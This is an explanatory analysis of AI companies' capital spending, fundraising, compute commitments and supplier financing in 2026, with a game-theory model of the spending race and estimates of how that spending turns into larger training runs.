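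Much of what the companies buy wears out quickly. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centres, which can last up to 40 years. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that about two thirds of its capex was for short-lived assets, chiefly processors. By October, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the share was about three quarters. The companies will have to replace this equipment within a few years just to maintain their capacity, which makes much of the spending closer to a recurring cost than to the one-off cost of a building.

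### Money raised by the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sell shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and about two dozen others (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The round valued the company at $852 billion. Over the years OpenAI has raised about $65 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank and about $30 billion from Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

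Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. That round valued it at $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing the record SpaceX set in June, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Some of the money went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

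Another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make AI chips or sell computing.

Anthropic has not yet spent most of the money that investors gave it before the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Revenue from customers has been covering its computing costs. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. For now, the investors' money is mainly a reserve that gives suppliers reason to believe Anthropic will pay them later.

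### Promises to rent

A cloud company takes less risk in building a data centre if a developer has already agreed to pay for years of capacity. Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than it holds in cash. Its prospectus lists commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud through July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

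Such contracts add to a cloud company's backlog of signed orders. Microsoft's backlog stood at $677 billion at the end of September, and the company expected to count about 30% of it as revenue within a year. In April the backlog was almost double what it had been a year earlier, but without OpenAI it had grown by only 26%. Much of the growth therefore depended on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

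Anthropic's total reported commitments rose from $517 billion in early September to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Some of the rise came from new deals, but the two totals also count different things.

The news site The Information published the $517 billion figure. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, points out that it was the reporters' tally of deals from the previous eleven months, some counted at their maximum value. It included up to $45 billion for computing from SpaceX, under a contract that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Later in September, Reuters reported a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, which it took from a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments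 Through 2045*.

Anthropic blacked out the total value of its contracts in the prospectus it published on 26 October. MarketWatch and The New York Times each added up the contracts and arrived at up to $807 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that this figure includes payments that depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

A week later, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. On 10 November the company updated this to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, with some payments running to 2045. This is the best figure for what Anthropic owes, but it covers a longer period and more kinds of contract than the $517 billion, so comparing the two exaggerates how fast the commitments grew.

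Only $70.7 billion of the total falls due by the end of September 2027, about half of what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. The commitments average less than $50 billion a year to 2045, but the payments will be uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year, and would have to grow by about half to match the cost of those five deals.

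OpenAI has less time to pay. Deutscher reports that in July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. By September it was forecasting that it would spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030.

The hyperscalers have also committed to future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Adding this total to the developers' commitments would count some computing twice, since Anthropic promises to pay Google for capacity and Google promises to pay its own suppliers for the equipment.

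### A lease that the chip supplier guarantees

On 26 October, Anthropic made a $63 billion deal that shows how supplier financing works. Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, is both the seller and the guarantor. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* sets out the terms, drawing on reporting by Fortune:

1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that exists to own the equipment.
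2. The new company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027.
4. If Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations and the equipment has to go on sale, Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding.

If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding, Broadcom's guarantee would ensure that the financiers recovered at least $29 billion. If the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the financiers would lose $11 billion. If it sold for $29 billion or more, Broadcom would pay nothing. The financiers therefore bear losses of up to 27.5% of the amount outstanding, and Broadcom bears any further losses, up to about $43 billion.

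Broadcom may also finance Anthropic's lease payments. Under a March agreement, Anthropic can cover eligible payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price, so $85 of debt becomes $100 of shares. If the October lease is eligible, Broadcom could be selling the equipment, guaranteeing the lease and lending Anthropic the money for the payments.

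Critics call deals like this circular. When a supplier finances its customer, its sales can rise without a matching rise in what outsiders pay for AI. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose orders, owe money on its guarantee and hold notes from a weakened borrower at the same time, while used chips sold for low prices. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says Google's chips are riskier to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, says supplier guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system.

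Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, defends the arrangement on the grounds that Broadcom needs it to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers. That explains why Broadcom agreed to it but does not make it safer. A better defence is that the financing is not entirely circular, because Anthropic's customers paid it nearly twice its compute bill in the first half of 2026. But this defence applies only to current bills, and the commitments for later years depend on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn.

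Circular investment can also make the investor's profits look larger. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon also provides Anthropic with a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Its total net income that quarter was $62.6 billion. The gain came from Anthropic's rising valuation, so Amazon would have to sell its stake or borrow against it to spend the gain on chips.

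### More computing or dearer parts

Some of the extra spending buys the same equipment at a higher price. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capital spending growth from 50% to 60%, largely because of higher prices and prepayments to suppliers. The change adds about $96 billion, based on its 2026 total of $957 billion. Little of that will buy extra computing in 2027, because most of it pays for price increases or for chips that may arrive later.

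In April, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company would spend $190 billion in calendar 2026 and attributed $25 billion of that to rising component costs, RTÉ reports. Those increases added about 15% to what would otherwise have been a $165 billion plan. In October, Hood again mentioned higher memory and storage costs.

If every hyperscaler lost the same share of its budget to higher prices, Vanguard's figure of 87% growth for 2026 would fall to about 62% in real terms. That assumption is crude, since companies buy different parts under different contracts, but even 62% is very fast growth. A dollar may still buy more computing than it did a year ago because newer chips do more work, although higher prices for parts slow that improvement.

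Microsoft's plan also shows that planned capex can fall without any decision to build less. In July the company lowered its 2026 figure from $190 billion to about $175 billion, after it began spreading the cost of its buildings over more years. CFO Dive reports that under this change more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases, which are outside capex. In October Microsoft lowered the figure again, to $170 billion, because other companies delivered capacity late.

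### Where the strain shows

The clearest sign of strain is in free cash flow, the operating cash a company has left after capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon (-$33.5 billion), Alphabet (-$9.1 billion) and Meta (-$2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since it listed in 2012). Microsoft's was $18.6 billion.

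Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% over twelve months, to $168.3 billion. Its free cash flow was still negative by $42.4 billion because it spent more than its operations brought in.

The four companies still lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to Finance.ua, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because its search business was slowing. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capex in 2027 to exceed their operating cash by about $163 billion. That is a lot to raise in a year, but it is only about a seventh of the capex the bank expects, so most of the money would still come from the companies' own businesses.

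Higher interest rates would hurt developers more than hyperscalers. An extra percentage point on the hyperscalers' $218 billion of bonds would cost them about $2.2 billion a year, less than a third of one per cent of this year's capex. Anthropic would pay $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion a year on its notes to Broadcom if it used all $42 billion. OpenAI has no rating from any major credit agency, so lenders charge it more for the uncertainty, according to Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls*.

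OpenAI is also finding it harder to sell shares. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It had collected $11 billion by 6 November and $15 billion by 12 November. By early December it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it still had to give investors more time. It has moved its public listing from this year to the first half of 2027.

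OpenAI needs the money more urgently than Anthropic does. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which relays the Financial Times. At that rate, the $20 billion OpenAI is trying to raise would cover about four and a half months of losses, or somewhat longer in practice because the loss includes pay in shares rather than cash. Investors are resisting OpenAI's price but have not stopped funding it, and the lower valuation is still 47% above March's.

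Anthropic's offering went better. It priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares that employees and investors may later receive. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at about $2 trillion on the same basis. Under30CEO reports that its market value was around $1.4 trillion by early December. If that figure includes the same shares, the price has fallen below the offering price. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, but a falling share price would make its next share sale harder and give OpenAI's investors another reason to bargain.

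In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

The hyperscalers have announced no such cut. Their combined spending plans for 2026 went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, and the top end fell because of Microsoft's late deliveries. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". In August, Goldman Sachs found that all its leading indicators of AI investment, including chip-equipment imports and rental prices for AI processors, were near the top of their range since 2022.

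Wall Street's longer-term forecasts are less optimistic. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts have underestimated this spending for years, so they may again be predicting a slowdown too early. If they are right this time, the growth in spending that has driven most of the increase in training compute will be almost over by the end of 2027.

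## Why developers keep raising their spending

Whether capital spending levels off after 2027, as Wall Street forecasts, depends on why companies are spending so much now. They may be responding to customers who want more AI than the companies can supply, in which case spending should slow when customers stop paying more. Or they may fear losing customers to rivals that build more, which could keep spending rising past that point for as long as companies can find the money.

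### A race that costs both companies money

Suppose two companies compete for a market that yields $100 billion a year in profit before computing costs. Each can spend $20 billion or $40 billion a year on computing. If they spend the same amount, they split the market evenly. If one spends more, it builds better models and takes 80% of the market. The table shows each company's profit after computing costs.

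| | B spends $20 billion | B spends $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends $20 billion** | A earns $30 billion, B earns $30 billion | A earns nothing, B earns $40 billion |
| **A spends $40 billion** | A earns $40 billion, B earns nothing | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion |

Company A earns more by spending $40 billion than by spending $20 billion, whichever amount Company B spends. If B spends $20 billion, A earns $40 billion instead of $30 billion. If B spends $40 billion, A earns $10 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same choice in this prisoner's dilemma, so both spend $40 billion and earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $30 billion each if both had spent $20 billion.

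The result depends on how much business the extra spending wins. In the example, an extra $20 billion moves $30 billion of profit from one company to the other. If it moved only $15 billion, both companies would do better to stay at $20 billion. The real market seems to shift quickly. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), and by the following autumn Anthropic's was larger.

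The example also assumes that the market stays the same size. Suppose instead that better models attract more customers, and the market grows to $160 billion when each company spends $40 billion, as in the race. Each then earns $40 billion, more than if both had held back.

Long construction times make it risky for companies to slow down together, though in principle they could, since they can see each other's published plans. A company that waited to see what its rivals built could not catch up quickly. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that Google plans its computing two to three years ahead and that its supply in 2026 reflected choices he made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

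### What executives say and do

Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects remarks from several executives who describe a choice like the one in the table. Pichai said in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because Alphabet could find other uses for surplus infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse for Meta to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it become possible in three.

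Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that if Anthropic bought too little computing power, it would have to send customers to its competitors, and if it bought too much, it could in the extreme case go bankrupt. Overbuilding is less risky for Alphabet and Meta, which have advertising income to absorb a mistake, than for a company that sells only AI. Amodei also said that competition pressures companies to push ahead, and that some were taking too much risk.

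Amazon's Andy Jassy gave a different reason in April 2026, saying that customers had already committed to buy capacity, so Amazon was not spending about $200 billion that year "on a hunch". All these executives had spending plans to defend, so their explanations are weaker evidence than what their companies do when spending becomes costly.

Meta's spending plans in October 2026 fit the fear of falling behind. It raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion, to $825 billion, and its shares fell 6.1% the next day, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, while its costs rose 68%, or about 36% without a large legal charge. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it cannot cite orders for computing to justify its spending,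 as Amazon can. AI may still be helping its advertising business, since the average price of its ads rose 14%.

Investors worry both about companies overspending and about them losing ground by spending too little, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. An executive who cut capital spending to reassure investors might therefore make them worry that the company would fall behind.

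OpenAI and Anthropic compete for investors as well as customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI hurried to get commitments for its funding round before Anthropic's stock-market listing. It met large funds in the same week as Anthropic's investor day. Some investors thought OpenAI wanted to lock in money that might otherwise go to Anthropic, and one person familiar with the plans said OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic's accounts prompted comparisons. This is good evidence that the two companies compete for capital, but weaker evidence that their rivalry decides how much computing OpenAI buys, because OpenAI also needed money for commitments it had already made.

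Competition with China adds to the pressure, according to Amodei, who mentions the need to compete with "authoritarian adversaries". TrendForce's 2027 capex forecast includes four Chinese companies, but American companies account for most of the total, so it is of little use for judging whether the Chinese companies are matching them.

### Revenue that supports the next round

Demand can push spending up even when developers don't fear rivals. A better model attracts customers, whose payments cover more computing. Investors and suppliers also become more willing to finance the next model.

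Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in 2025 implies revenue of roughly $13 billion that year. For 2026, the best way to compare the two is by annualised revenue, which scales the latest sales up to a full year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
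|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Annualised, end of July 2026 | | About $65 billion |
| Annualised, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
| Annualised, end of October 2026 | | About $81 billion |
| Annualised, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | |

Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording all $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, recording only the share it keeps. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Net accounting would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6% to 10%,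 from $81 billion to between $73 billion and $76 billion, which is still about 1.5 times OpenAI's.

Annualising can exaggerate short-term changes because it projects one unusually busy month across the whole year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the results. With $5 billion of usage sales and $1 billion of subscriptions, it would report $77 billion.

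In autumn 2026 many investors believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion, when it was about $50 billion. They had assumed a figure of $40 billion for August, and when OpenAI told them that revenue had grown 70%, they applied that growth to their own figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the mistake to applying Anthropic's way of calculating revenue to OpenAI. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell when the actual figure came out.

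### The slowdown in autumn 2026

Investors had a better reason to worry about growth at Anthropic. Its revenue rose about 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Revenue had risen about twelvefold over a year, though some reports mistook the 47% for annual growth. From July to September, annualised revenue grew only about 4% to 5% a month. Some investors argued that Anthropic should list at about $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion it wanted, and cut their forecasts for its year-end annualised revenue to about $74 billion.

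Anthropic passed that level two months early. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, or about 14%, to $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026). One month does not establish a trend, but the revised forecast had assumed too sharp a slowdown.

OpenAI, by contrast, fell behind its revenue targets. In October it told investors to expect annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Sales surged after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September but stalled after GPT-6.2, which had a more mixed reception. People familiar with the matter attributed much of the slowdown to GPT-6.2.

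OpenAI's experience in the autumn supports the idea that better models raise revenue, but it also shows how unreliable that return can be. A developer pays for computing whether or not customers like the model. Google did better with Gemini 4 Argon, which drew far heavier use than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

### The profits that would justify the spending

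Companies' capital spending is evidence of what they expect to earn. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used investment data to infer how much productivity would have to rise to make the spending worthwhile. They assumed that companies keep buying equipment until one more dollar of it would return only what it costs, so companies want more equipment when it becomes more productive.

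Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector follows this formula:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Y is output, K is the stock of equipment and buildings, z is productivity, and α is one third. Each additional piece of equipment raises output by less than the one before, so buying more eventually becomes unprofitable. In this formula, when z rises by a given percentage, the most profitable amount of K rises by the same percentage. The growth in the capital that companies want therefore shows how much they believe productivity has grown.

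Wachter and Wachter applied this to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They assumed that the companies' $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced equipment that was wearing out or becoming obsolete. If a quarter of the stock needs replacing each year, the stock was worth $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027 they put total investment at $2,452 billion. Taking out replacement costs leaves enough to expand the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its earlier size:

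(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

So the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The same assumptions give a rough target for earnings. Each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year, with 25 cents covering replacement and 15 cents providing the return investors require. A stock of $1,670 billion would have to earn about $670 billion a year before replacement costs, compared with about $250 billion for the stock in 2022. If investors accepted a return of 10%, the target would be about $580 billion. The ratio of 2.7 between the earnings required from the two stocks would not change, because the same required return applies to both.

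The result is more sensitive to how long equipment lasts. Wachter and Wachter's formula gives 2.2 instead of 2.7 if equipment is replaced more slowly, at 15% a year. They prefer the higher figure because they treat the change in productivity as real rather than a product of accounting assumptions. The calculation also includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which the companies have not yet spent. If capex stayed at the $755 billion they use for 2026, the factor would be about 2.4, so the conclusion does not depend on another year of rapid growth.

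A more serious problem is the assumption that companies are investing wisely. The calculation measures what managers must believe if they are maximising profit, and those beliefs could be wrong. Competing companies may also build more in total than the market can support, because each hopes to take customers from the others. To address this, Wachter and Wachter calculated the increase for each company as if it were the only survivor. It ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

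This shows that every company is investing as though it expects large gains, but it does not correct for the effect of the race. In the two-company example, both companies double their spending although the market has not grown. An observer who assumed that the spending was worthwhile for the two companies combined would wrongly conclude that AI had become more productive. The 2.7 is therefore best read as the increase companies need, not as evidence that they will get it.

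Wachter and Wachter also estimated how the investment could affect the wider economy. If productivity in the AI sector makes no further jump, AI adds about 5% to American output by 2030. One more jump of the same size would raise this to about 20%, and two more to 58%. They give these outcomes probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, assuming a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so these probabilities are not forecasts drawn from the investment data.

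### The case that it is a bubble

Critics of the boom argue that spending has run far ahead of the income that could pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $130 billion, a fifth of the $670 billion that the capital stock would need to earn, and much of that revenue goes on costs. The comparison is harsh because it leaves out what the hyperscalers earn from other cloud customers and from using AI in their own products, but it shows how much the case for the spending depends on future growth. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if revenue falls short, The Business Times reports.

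The usual precedents are railways and telecommunications. Zuckerberg has described how companies in such booms build something valuable, borrow too much, and fail when demand arrives a few years late. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than later demand justified. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP. By their count, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was 1.2% in 2025 and will be 2.4% in 2026, though this includes spending outside the United States. Some borrowers already look vulnerable. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, had borrowed nearly $50 billion when the prices of its shares and debt fell sharply in October 2026.

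Defenders reply that existing computing capacity is fully used. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google was "supply-constrained" and that its capital spending was a response to demand, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. By October he was saying that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. The shortage is strong evidence against a glut today but weaker evidence about 2028, because it reflects what companies ordered around 2024, when they were spending far less. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that some newer cloud companies were planning huge amounts of computing without the revenue or buyers to support it.

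Revenue growth is the better reply, because it shows that people outside the industry are paying. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this argument in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are also the hyperscalers' customers, and thinks the data centres already under construction carry close to the ordinary risk of owning shares. Her assessment is less reassuring about commitments for the 2030s.

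Another reply is that overbuilt infrastructure can remain useful after its investors lose money. The financial historian John Turner calls this a "useful bubble". The American railway network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Companies abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but mostly decades later, when cars and highways had taken over much of the railways' traffic.

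AI chips fit this precedent poorly because they may be obsolete before the demand arrives, whereas a railway line could still be used if traffic took years to grow. The chips' short life would at least shorten any glut, because surplus capacity would disappear within a few years if companies stopped replacing it.

### Separating rivalry from demand

Rivalry and demand both raise total capital spending, so we cannot tell from the total which explanation is right. Revenue per dollar spent on computing is more useful. It halves in the two-company race, because each company doubles its spending on computing without gaining revenue.

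Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing tripled in the first nine months of 2026, from $0.58 to $1.77. Financial Express reports that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in that period. That implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, while revenue rose from about $2.6 billion to $33.2 billion. Revenue per dollar slipped slightly during the year, from about $1.82 in the first half to $1.70 in the third quarter. If it keeps falling, the evidence of demand will weaken.

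Google Cloud's results also support demand as an explanation, though less clearly than they first appear to. Its third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion (24% of revenue) to $11.1 billion (36%), according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). But Alphabet reports much of its AI research elsewhere in its accounts, in a category that lost $7.7 billion that quarter. Charging that entire loss to the cloud business would cut its profit to $3.5 billion, or 11% of revenue. That would understate the cloud business's profit, because Google's search business uses the research too.

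The clearest evidence of rivalry is how Google divides its scarce computing. Pichai says research and frontier models at Google DeepMind get first claim on it, even though this means "forgoing short-term revenues" from cloud customers. A company interested only in current demand would sell that capacity. Google may expect the research to attract more customers later, but it is giving up sales now to avoid losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic also uses most of its computing for research and development, as Tom's Hardware reported from its prospectus.

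Demand therefore seems to better explain how much capacity the industry adds, while rivalry seems to better explain how much of it goes into new models. The two are hard to fully separate, because companies compete by making better models, which also attract customers. Their separate effects on spending will be easier to judge if revenue stops growing, because a developer that still added computing capacity beyond its existing contracts would be acting mainly on rivalry or on a hope of future demand.

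According to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026), the Swiss bank UBS says the changes that could mark a turning point include slower revenue growth at AI developers, less use of cloud capacity, and falling AI prices that don't attract enough new use. In the third quarter, cloud growth was still accelerating at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for two months, while Anthropic's rose 14% in October, so some of the weakness may be specific to OpenAI rather than caused by a fall in demand for AI.

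## How spending turns into larger training runs

In 2023 the hyperscalers' capex fell by 3%, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Buyers had shifted their spending to AI chips, especially Nvidia's new H100. In 2025 capex rose by 73%, but the largest known training run hardly grew. xAI's Grok 3, released that February, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, released in July, used about 5 × 10^26.

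Larger training runs need more money. Turning that money into working chips takes months or years, and the developer then has to decide how many of those chips to use for one model.

### Why the largest runs outgrew the chip supply

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, roughly the product of a 3.5-fold yearly rise in the cost of frontier runs and a 1.49-fold yearly rise in computing power per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better chips for a quarter.

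Better chips add to the size of training runs in bursts. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, came to account for most new spending. A developer that wanted a larger run in early 2024 had to get almost all of the increase by spending more.

The same calculation applies to the whole industry. If capex grows by 73% a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, new capacity should grow about 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024. The largest training runs use the same chips as the rest of the industry, so they grew faster only because developers increased spending on them much faster than the industry increased its capex.

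If the computing used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the runs' share of that capacity doubles each year. The share started out tiny, but it cannot keep doubling forever. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large runs might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the world's AI chips could do about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training would take 0.25% of that. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need all the world's AI computing in eight or nine years.

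A developer's next training run is probably limited by the number of chips that it controls, that are close enough together to train one model, and that it can spare for several months, rather than by the world's total stock.

### Longer runs and why they stop helping

The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 large language models. Renting chips for 1.4 times as long costs 1.4 times as much, so the 3.5-fold yearly rise in cost already includes this growth. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 shows that spending on the chips running at any one time rose 2.5-fold a year.

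Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. At the growth rates above, the share is closer to a fifth. The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods.

Run length has to level off because methods and chips keep improving. Suppose a developer has fixed a release date and is deciding when to start. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older methods and hardware. The useful result is then proportional to

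L × e^(−gL)

where L is the length of the run in years and g is the rate of improvement the developer gives up by starting early. This expression is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold (an older and slightly lower figure than 1.49), or about 4.05-fold together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

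The gains shrink well before that point. By the same formula, a three-month run achieves about two thirds of the best possible result and a six-month run achieves 94%. A year-long run also achieves 94% but costs twice as much as the six-month one. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days and GPT-4.5 for between 90 and 165, so it could still have gained something from longer runs, but not much.

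On past trends, frontier training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027. The 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers enlarge their clusters faster or spread each run over more clusters.

The calculation simplifies the choice. Developers can add new chips partway through a run, as Epoch AI points out, and can sometimes adopt a better method too. Both options make longer runs more worthwhile. Faster research would shorten the best length, to under six months if methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

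### From a chip order to a working cluster

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. A hyperscaler's spending on a new site in late 2026 will appear in capex straight away but do little for training until late 2028. Spending on chips adds computing power sooner if a building is ready. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips.

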